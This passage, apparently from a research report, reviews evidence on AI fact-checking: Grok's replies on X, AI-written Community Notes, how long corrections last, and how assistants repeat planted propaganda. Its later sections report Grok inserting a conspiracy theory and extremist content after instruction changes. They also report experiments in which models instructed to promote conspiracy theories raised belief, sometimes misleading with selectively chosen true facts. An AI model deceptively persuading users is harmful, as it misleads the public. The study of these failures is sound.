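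Neither result rules out substitution, because individual users could still be switching to Grok. Someone who once would have requested a note may now tag Grok, while the post stays popular enough to attract notes from other people. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same contributors before and after they first used Grok. In Li and Bakker's study, 2.6% of the human notes linked to one of Grok's answers, so some volunteers do use it in their work.

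### Is AI replacing the volunteers who write notes?

AI programs that write notes compete more directly with volunteers. X opened Community Notes to these programs in September 2025, and their share of the notes shown to the public has grown quickly.

| Period | Share of visible notes written by AI |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5–10% |
| December 2025 | 11% |
| First weeks of January 2026 | about 18% |
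| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3% |

The autumn count comes from Columbia Journalism Review and the others from Indicator. The counts for autumn and May each cover eight AI accounts.

The share of AI notes could rise without volunteers writing less, because AI notes could be adding to theirs. But if the number of visible human notes had stayed the same between December and May, the total would have had to grow by almost 80% for the human share to fall from 89% to about 50%. In January, Indicator described Community Notes as already in gentle decline, with the AI notes partly hiding it. Some of the AI's gain therefore seems likely to have come from a fall in human notes, but the shares alone can't show how much.

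Li and Bakker's data show that AI notes can add to coverage. Their program wrote notes on 1,597 posts, and 783 of these, about half, had no note from a volunteer. Volunteers might have written notes on some of those posts if the AI had not done so first, but probably not many, because the AI's notes usually came late.

Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the product, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes shows how much people value them. Raters do like the notes, but the growth also reflects how many the programs submit. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reports that one program, which X had given the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle, published 1,143 notes in eleven weeks and 25 in a single day. In Li and Bakker's study, X showed a smaller share of AI notes than of human ones, but a program with an ordinary success rate can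 still publish the most notes if it submits far more than any person could.

X showed a smaller share of the AI's notes than of all human notes on the same posts, but the AI's share was higher than that of 84.7% of individual human writers. Most of these people write notes only occasionally, but the AI's share was also higher than that of 78.4% of people who had written at least 30 notes.

Even before AI arrived, a small share of volunteers wrote much of the useful material. According to Indicator, the most active 7.5% of writers produced half of all helpful notes in 2024. That was still thousands of people, whereas eight AI programs produced half in May 2026. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, counted only 27 enrolled AI accounts in data up to March 2026. Indicator found that the programs' languages and topics reflect how their owners set them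 up. If several programs search the same way, they may also miss the same posts and make the same mistakes, which was less likely with thousands of independent writers.

X has also introduced collaborative notes, which keep people involved in the writing. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes the process. When users flag a post, a language model drafts a note and contributors rate the draft. Li and Bakker expect people to remain better than AI at handling new situations, niche subjects, fast-moving events and posts that depend on social or cultural context. The complaints about unnecessary notes support their expectation about social and cultural context, but their study did not measure the other areas.

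X's rules let AI write Community Notes but not rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), which presents X's system for AI writers, calls human contributors the "ultimate authority" because they decide which notes appear, whoever wrote them. The fall in ratings that Zhou and Hou found is therefore more serious than the fall in notes, because AI can write the notes that departing volunteers would have written but can't replace their ratings. When volunteers stop rating, more notes, whether written by people or AI, get too few ratings to be shown publicly.

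## Does the effect last, and do people learn to judge for themselves?

Someone may remember a month after a fact-check that a photo was fake and still be no better at spotting the next one. The evidence on both lasting effects and learning comes mostly from conversations with chatbots, which are longer and more personal than a public reply from Grok. In the best-known experiment, beliefs that changed during such a conversation stayed changed for two months. In the experiment closest to a short fact-check, most of the gain was gone after ten days. Neither kind of help clearly made people better at judging new claims alone.

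### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

The claim that AI can durably correct false beliefs goes back to Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). People who rated it below 50 did not continue.

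In the first of two experiments, 60% of the believers then discussed their theory with the model for three rounds. The model was given their stated reasons and told to talk them out of the belief. The other 40% had a similar conversation on a neutral subject. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes.

Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed it than in the comparison group. Of those who had discussed it, 27.4% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. In the second experiment, the difference in how far belief fell was 12.3 points.

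The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in their beliefs since the end of the conversation. At two months, the 95% confidence interval for the change was −2.2 to +2.3 points, so the effect cannot have faded much. About 14% of participants did not return, but if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

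These figures come from the original article, whose data contained errors. In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied their rules for excluding participants as the article described, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which cut the number of believers analysed from 2,190 to 2,044. Their summary still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months, so the errors seem to have affected the details more than the conclusion. However, the two-month result comes from only one experiment with about 750 believers.

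### What replications have confirmed

Other experiments have reproduced the immediate effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had done so twice (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found it again in two experiments with 2,193 people, reported in *Just the Facts*. Their main measure was belief immediately after the exchange, so they do not test whether the effect lasts.

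The best additional evidence that the effect lasts concerns a different kind of belief, misconceptions that people already hold. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI dialogue about a participant's misconception with a textbook passage and with an AI dialogue on a neutral subject. Ten days later, belief in the misconception was lowest after the AI dialogue about it, somewhat higher after the textbook passage and highest after the neutral dialogue. After two months, the neutral group still believed it most, but the gap between the other two groups had narrowed. Part of the dialogue's advantage over the textbook may therefore be temporary.

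The effect is also smaller when a conspiracy theory is new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Conversations with a language model lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject. That is about half the effect on older theories, possibly because there was less evidence to cite. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more on urging people to wait for more information.

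### Ten days after an AI's verdict

The experiment in *Althea* comes closest to a follow-up study of ordinary AI fact-checks. Participants judged whether claims were supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The claims came from fact-checking organisations and covered subjects such as public health and international relations.

One group received an AI-written verdict with its supporting sources. A second worked through the evidence with the AI's guidance, choosing which checks to run. A third read unrelated news. A fourth group, recruited later, checked the claims on their own with any tools they liked. About ten days later, participants judged claims without the AI. The table shows the share they got right.

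| Group | Claims checked on the first day | Same claims ten days later | New claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict | 85.2% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided AI | 84.1% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 58.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |

The first three rows cover only people who returned. For the own-search group, the first-day figure covers everyone who took part.

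On the first day, people who saw the AI's verdict were 27.0 points more accurate than people who read unrelated news. Ten days later, the gap on the same claims was 8.2 points, a drop of about 70%. For the guided version, the drop was about 65%.

People who had only read unrelated news also did worse the second time. One possible reason is the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. The researchers never told participants which claims were true, so only what people remembered of the AI's answer could counter this effect.

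The sharp drop is hard to reconcile with the two-month result on conspiracy theories, but the experiments differed. The conspiracy believers each discussed one theory they already held, and the model responded to their own reasons for it. Althea's participants judged a set of claims the researchers had picked. Many probably had no opinion on these claims beforehand, and a verdict on one of several unfamiliar claims is easy to forget.

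The measures also differed. A small change in confidence barely affects a 0–100 rating, but it can move someone's answer from "refuted" to "not enough evidence", which counts as wrong. Some of the apparent fading may therefore reflect small changes of mind. Even so, people who remembered the verdict would have answered correctly, so many had evidently forgotten it.

### Judging new claims without the AI

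*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people from the United States and the United Kingdom for a month, with sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged four pairs of headlines and images, two real and two fake, without help. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

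The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, searched the web and tried to persuade people of the correct answer. The researchers had removed the items it misjudged beforehand, so the result shows the effect of an accurate assistant. People's accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 points when they discussed an item with the chatbot.

This help did not carry over to new items. In week 4, people's accuracy on new items straight after the conversations was 15.3 points lower than in week 0 (with a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way, calculated from the reported statistics). Nearly all of the drop was on fake items, while accuracy on real ones held steady, so people had become worse at telling them apart.

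The experiment supports the paper's title, since participants showed no sign of learning to spot fakes. It gives weaker support to the researchers' suggestion that using the AI may erode the skill. Every participant used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether accuracy would have fallen anyway, for example because the later fakes were harder or people were losing interest. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a fall that could be due to chance. Accuracy after the conversations fell more sharply, which Rani and colleagues think may come partly from short-term dependence or tiredness.

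The Althea experiment did have a comparison group. On new claims, people who had used either version of the AI did about as well (60.8% and 58.7%) as people who had read unrelated news (61.4%). One session with the AI did not measurably improve their ability to check claims, and it did not clearly worsen it. Repeated use over months could have a different effect, but neither experiment lasted long enough to show it.

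The people who had searched for themselves scored 77.1% on the new claims, far above everyone else. This fits a well-known finding in education that people learn and remember more when they work out an answer than when they are given it. But the evidence is shaky, because the researchers did not assign people to this group at random alongside the others, and only 45.8% of the group returned, against 67% to 75% of the other groups. Those who came back may have been the keenest. The group also did at least as well on new claims with no tools as it had on the first day with a search engine, which is surprising if searching was what helped. The researchers report that the group stayed ahead even under a pessimistic assumption about its dropouts.

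In the experiment described earlier, encouraging people to search made them more likely to believe false articles. Searching probably works best on claims like Althea's, most of which fact-checkers had already settled.

The evidence is mixed on whether an AI that asks questions teaches people more than one that gives answers. In Rani and colleagues' month-long study, people whose chatbot conversations contained more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes unaided (a correlation of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match), and people whose chatbot gave the answer at the start were worse (−0.31). But the study looked at 21 conversational strategies, so some of these correlations may be due to chance, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. In a direct test, people who used Althea's guided version did no better on new claims than people who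 had only received a verdict.

Some conversations about conspiracy theories seem to have made people less suspicious in general. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a man over a second. Participants who had discussed their theory about the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. After the Kirk experiment, a similar follow-up found no effect on beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in conspiracy theories in general was 3.3 points lower, though the confidence interval nearly reached zero. These surveys measured suspicion, and people can become less suspicious without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

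### One message among other people's opinions

A public reply from Grok appears among replies from other users, whose opinions may strengthen or weaken its effect. In late 2024, Proma, Pate and colleagues studied this setting with 1,265 people in networks of 10 to 28, reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025). In each of three rounds, participants rated a political statement on a five-point scale and gave a reason. They then read three other people's responses in the control condition, or two people's responses and one message from a bot in the AI condition. Everyone could then change their rating and choose three accounts to follow in the next round.

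The bot already had the correct answer about whether the statement was true. It drew on news articles and adapted its style to each reader, based on a prediction of the news sources and kinds of argument that person preferred. Participants knew they might meet a bot but were not told which response came from one.

Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points in the AI condition and 0.10 in the control condition, where participants saw only other people's responses. Replacing one of those responses with the bot's message therefore added about a quarter of a point. This shows that a single message can work without a conversation, even alongside competing opinions.

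Most people in the AI condition (70.2%) followed the bot at least once. Proma and colleagues also report that people in this condition chose to follow accounts with more accurate beliefs than the control group did. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4, the followed accounts averaged 1.55 in the AI condition and 2.02 in the control condition.

Much of that gap may come from the way they calculated it. To avoid giving the AI condition credit for the bot itself, they dropped the most accurate of the three accounts each person followed. Suppose three human accounts score 1, 2 and 3, with 1 the most accurate. Someone in the control condition who follows all three loses the 1, leaving an average of 2.5. Someone who follows the bot and two of those accounts at random loses the bot, leaving an average of 2.0. That half-point difference is slightly larger than the one the study found, and it arises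 without any difference in whom people prefer to follow.

The effect on individual beliefs does not have this problem, but the researchers measured it moments after people read the message, when other users had little chance to argue back. In a real network, a corrected reader keeps seeing posts from the same friends, who may repeat the false claim. The experiment suggests that other people's opinions matter, but it does not show whether they weaken a correction over time.

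### What carries over to a reply under a post

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether short AI fact-checks under social media posts have a lasting effect. The experiments on short checks covered earlier measured belief or sharing only at the time, and the studies of Grok on X could not measure belief. Estimates of how long the effect lasts have to come from experiments on longer or more personal corrections.

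The immediate effect does not seem to require a long conversation. *Just the Facts* removed features of the original dialogue one at a time. The effect held when the AI's responses were half as long, when people knew the AI was trying to persuade them, and when its instructions were to inform rather than persuade. A single message in place of the dialogue also worked. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

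That result favours short replies if they contain evidence. Many of Grok's replies contain little, since most name no source. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran an experiment with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. They found that AI conversations reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong.

The single message in *Just the Facts* also had an advantage over a public reply, because the AI wrote it after reading why that particular person believed the theory. Grok answers the post and whoever tagged it, but other readers may believe the claim for different reasons. The experiments on breaking events suggest that tailoring matters. Participants who read a fixed list of known facts changed their beliefs by only about one point more than people who had discussed something unrelated, while tailored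 conversations added another six points. A reader who tells Grok their objection and gets an answer is closer to having one of those conversations than someone who scrolls past the thread.

The readers differ too. The conspiracy experiments included only people who already believed the theory, often for reasons they could explain. Many people who see a doubtful post are new to the claim, so they have less belief to undo but also less reason to remember the correction. Althea's participants are more like these people, so its ten-day result is the better guide to whether the effect of a verdict under a post lasts. Even that result may overstate the effect, because participants were paid to consider each claim and saw the sources.

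On X, a false claim can also reappear without its correction. A reader may see Grok's answer about a video in one thread, then come across the same video in another a week later, when it seems familiar. The fading of a correction's effect matters less to people who tag Grok every time, because they get a new answer in about a minute, but it matters more when they pass a story on from memory.

It is also unknown how long the effect of a wrong verdict lasts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that a later correction could reverse the effect of an AI that had argued for a false theory. But a reader misled by an unintentional mistake from Grok may never see a correction.

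## How can an AI assistant spread or entrench a false claim?

An assistant can give a false verdict because it answers before anyone has the facts, misreads a picture, repeats an unreliable web page it found in a search, or follows instructions that its owner has changed. Journalists and fact-checkers have documented all four. Experiments also show that, when instructed to, a model can raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it can lower it. How often an ordinary wrong reply leaves a lasting false belief is unknown because nobody has tracked its readers.

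### Answering before the facts are in

Grok usually replies within a minute, but in the first hours of a news event it may find little reliable reporting. *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, a 2026 conference paper on Grok's checks of political misinformation, found that Grok was least accurate when a false claim first appeared and improved as experts weighed in. An average, such as its rate of agreement with fact-checkers, does not show that its early answers are less accurate.

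During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, many people asked chatbots whether the videos and claims in their feeds were real. Grok misidentified old footage from Khartoum, the capital of Sudan, according to an AFP report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

Early reports can mislead an assistant even when they come from established newspapers. In June 2025 The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au spread a claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Cargolux, a Luxembourg cargo airline, replied that its tracking data showed none of its flights entering Iranian airspace. Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. NewsGuard explains that models tend to reproduce what is most widespread online, and many articles carried the claim, while the denial was a single statement on the airline's website. A filter like MUSE's, which admits only well-rated publishers,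 might not have caught the error, since NewsGuard rates The Telegraph 75 out of 100 for reliability and News.com.au 100.

### Misreading pictures

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, used APIs to ask five models (ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Google's Gemini) about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. It recorded 39 major errors in five months.

One picture seemed to show a broken window inside a Ryanair cabin after a passenger was nearly sucked out of a plane. Most of the models called it real, but Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* explains that it is AI-generated and doesn't match real photos of the damage. The models may have made this mistake partly because the incident was real, so a search would have turned up news reports that confirmed the event but not the picture.

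Some models gave the correct answer days later, often citing Full Fact's article, while others kept giving the wrong one. Google objected that the models were out of date and that the API doesn't represent what ordinary users see. That is a fair point, but public versions don't always do better. Renault and colleagues found that Grok's API versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than its public bot did.

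Full Fact had found similar errors in 2025 in Google Lens, which searches the web for a picture and may put an AI summary above the results. Social media users had passed off a video of a crowded beach in Goa, India, as asylum seekers arriving in Dover. According to The Independent, the summary for a still from that video described it as showing people on Dover Beach. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information* lists other cases involving the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The summaries probably repeated false captions because a picture search finds other copies of the picture, which often carry the same caption.

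Assistants also make the opposite mistake and call real footage old or fake. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* describes how people believed Grok's false claim that footage MSNBC showed in 2025 was from 2017. Recordings from local TV stations confirmed the 2025 date.

Questions about whether an image or video is authentic make up a small share of all requests. But if the requests that Wack and Warren collected are typical, Grok received about 24,000 of these questions in January and February 2026.

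### Repeating what the search returns

Web search gives an assistant newer information, but that can include false claims people have planted online. One such claim was that eight million people in Taiwan, more than a third of the population, had signed an online petition against the president. NewsGuard found Microsoft's Copilot repeating it and citing AmigoNews.net. The French government's agency for monitoring foreign interference says that Chinese state media employees run that site and twelve other fake news sites. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Assistants differ in how well they judge a source, so bad search results don't always lead to a bad answer.

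The best-known large-scale attempt to plant claims is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found ten leading chatbots repeated the network's arguments a third of the time. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, described earlier, attributes the problem to a shortage of credible sources instead. The two explanations are compatible, since thousands of copies of a claim should matter most when nobody reliable has written about it. Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) describes propaganda as filling such gaps. According to NPR, Wack has also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

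Chatbots have also stopped refusing to answer. The Decoder compares NewsGuard's August 2024 and August 2025 audits, which tested ten chatbots on known false claims. Refusals fell from 31% to zero, and false answers rose from 18% to 35%. Correct answers must therefore have risen from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that the changes made the chatbots more useful for some prompts.

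Among questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%. If they had answered every question in 2024 with the same accuracy, 26% of all responses would have been false instead of 18%. The end of refusals therefore accounts for about half of the overall rise from 18% to 35%. The other half comes from lower accuracy on the questions they answered, possibly because the ones they used to refuse were harder.

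When searching the web, an assistant that accepts a false assumption in a question may also favour weak sources that support it, according to *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025). This matters on X, where some people tag Grok to win support for their own side.

An assistant's answers can become sources. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that Grok writes, and found that Grokipedia sometimes cites conversations with the Grok chatbot. If another assistant then cites Grokipedia, a mistake by Grok could look like a fact with two sources. Nobody has yet traced a false claim that spread this way.

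### When the owner changes the instructions

A chatbot's owner gives it standing instructions that apply to every conversation. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory, into replies on unrelated subjects. Its owner, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions and began publishing them.

xAI updated Grok in July 2025. Musk had long complained that Grok parroted "woke" content, according to the magazine International Finance, and promised that users would "notice a difference". Grok was soon posting antisemitic stereotypes and praising Hitler. xAI apologised and reversed some of the changes. It said Grok had echoed extremist users because new instructions told it to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The same month, people noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before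 answering, including for a question about the conflict in the Middle East that didn't mention him.

These episodes were easy to spot because the answers were so strange. Removing a few news outlets from the search would be much harder to notice and would affect every answer at once, whereas no single contributor can change what thousands of Community Notes writers do. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders notice some changes, but not changes in the model's training. Nobody measured whether the 2025 replies changed anyone's beliefs, so the episodes show only that one company can quickly change what millions of people read.

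### How chatbots handled foreign propaganda

In August 2026 NPR reported on a test it had run with NewsGuard of how AI assistants and search engines handle foreign propaganda. The test used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions, in English, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. They also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three sometimes show above their results.

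NPR counted a response as a debunk if it opened with a correct answer or challenged the false premise, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It scored a response that met only some of these conditions as muddled and one that met none as a complete failure.

The chatbots debunked the claims in about three-quarters of their answers (roughly 135 of 180). For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot pointed out that the premise was false.

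NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only the cases where they didn't challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. This standard was generous to search engines, since one good link was enough to pass and a reader might open a different link. The chatbots still failed less often.

The AI summaries debunked most of the stories, but less often than the chatbots did, and they left false stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries mostly debunked the stories, Bing's mostly did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for under half of the questions, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

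Some of the muddled answers would mislead a reader who stopped early. One false story said that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. A warning that Meta AI had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of the answer.

### Why these tests don't give an error rate

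Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. This doesn't weaken the comparison between chatbots and search engines, because both were tested on the same questions, but it is a good reason not to conclude that chatbots are wrong a quarter of the time.

The first problem is that every claim in the test was false, so an assistant that called everything false would get a perfect score. The early version of ChatGPT that DeVerna and colleagues tested would have scored very well, even though it failed to confirm most true headlines.

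The second problem is that the researchers chose claims they knew someone was trying to spread. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 questions people ask concern such claims, and that an assistant gets five of those 20 wrong. Its overall error rate is 5.4% if it gets 5% of the other 980 wrong and 25% if it gets 25% of them wrong, but the test gives the same score in both cases.

NewsGuard's regular audits are harsher. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* takes ten claims from a catalogue of known falsehoods and asks about them in three styles, imitating a neutral user, someone who already believes the claim, and someone trying to produce propaganda. An answer that repeats the claim with only a note of caution counts as misinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the difficult prompts on the grounds that some people do arrive with an agenda. These prompts are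 a sensible way to test how easily someone can push a chatbot into error, but they don't measure how often it makes errors without being pushed. Full Fact's count of 39 errors doesn't show how often errors occur either.

Results also vary a lot by task. DW, the German broadcaster, describes a test in which eight AI search tools had to identify the article that an excerpt came from. They failed 60% of the time, and Grok failed 94%. But on posts that people had asked about, Grok agreed with fact-checkers almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

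A sample of real requests, like the one Renault and colleagues used, is a better guide to everyday accuracy than a test with planted claims. Experiments on what people learn also help. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people, in which talking to an AI improved political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. An assistant can therefore fail badly on planted claims and still leave most people better informed.

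### Can a model raise false beliefs as well as lower them?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues report four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested how persuasive a model can be when told to mislead. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The average initial rating in the first experiment was 55. Participants then discussed the theory with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again.

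| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two rows show no significant difference between raising and lowering belief. The standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards made almost no difference. The researchers had given the models permission to lie in every row except the third.

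Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote a theory by almost two-thirds but barely affected its power to debunk one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed, often because it began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

The instruction did not remove the effect entirely, because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A fact-checker who checks each sentence would miss much of this. Among the newer models, persuasion depended little on false claims. When promoting a theory, Claude made fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini (41% against 82% and 89%) but raised belief at least as much.

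Unlike the other new models, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations where the researchers had told it to argue in favor, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, although the other three companies had not.

In the first experiment, the misleading model also increased participants' trust in AI more than the debunking model did (by 0.52 points, compared with 0.37, on a seven-point scale), and participants rated its arguments as stronger and more informative. This may be because it agreed with a theory they already found plausible. People's good opinion of an assistant is therefore poor evidence that its answers are right.

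Debunking had a larger effect than promotion on two measures. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After promotion by Grok or Claude, it rose by fewer than nine points, an increase that could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe.

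These experiments measured what a model can do on purpose in a conversation with undecided people, so they don't show how a mistaken two-sentence reply affects someone scrolling past. The nearest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that a wrong "true" verdict raised trust in a false headline by less than half a point on a five-point scale.

### When a wrong reply becomes proof

In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs that some users said were fake. According to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, one of these users cited a screenshot of a Grok reply claiming that a reverse image search could not find the source. Another Grok reply dated the photographs to the 2021 US withdrawal from Afghanistan, and an influencer cited the same answer from ChatGPT. PolitiFact found that both assistants were wrong and that the San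 Francisco Chronicle had published the photographs. The argument continued for hours before Grok corrected its answer.

When two assistants make the same mistake, each answer can seem to independently confirm the other. A screenshot of a wrong answer can also keep circulating after the assistant has changed its answer. NewsGuard has seen people with an agenda ask chatbots leading questions and then cite the replies to make false claims look credible. These cases show that AI assistants can help spread false claims, but not how often this happens or how many onlookers it convinces.

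For a wrong reply to entrench a claim, people must see it, believe it and go on believing it after a correction. The evidence for these steps is uneven. Most of Grok's replies get few views, although nobody has counted the views of screenshots. Experiments show that people's beliefs shift towards wrong verdicts. He and colleagues found that calling a true claim false did more damage than calling a false claim true, so cases like Newsom's photographs may be more harmful.

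The only direct evidence on the last step is encouraging. After a model had persuaded people of a theory, Costello and colleagues told them that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. But these people received the correction immediately, along with an admission that they had been misled. A user who saw Grok's first answer about Newsom's photographs would have had to return to the thread to see the second.

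### When people dismiss a correct reply

A correct reply can also fail to persuade readers who think the assistant is biased towards the left or towards Musk. Both groups could cite the 2025 episodes. Musk had said that Grok repeated "woke" content, and the July update showed that his company could change how Grok answered.

Such doubts probably weaken a correction without cancelling it, as they did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Research on human fact-checks suggests that dismissing a correction seldom makes someone more attached to the false claim. Most people who reject Grok's answer probably believe what they believed before.

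People could still help a false claim survive by dismissing AI fact-checks selectively, quoting an assistant when it agrees with them and calling it biased when it doesn't. No study has tracked how the same users respond to both kinds of answer. Grok and Perplexity sometimes contradict each other, so a user can ask both and post only the answer that suits them.
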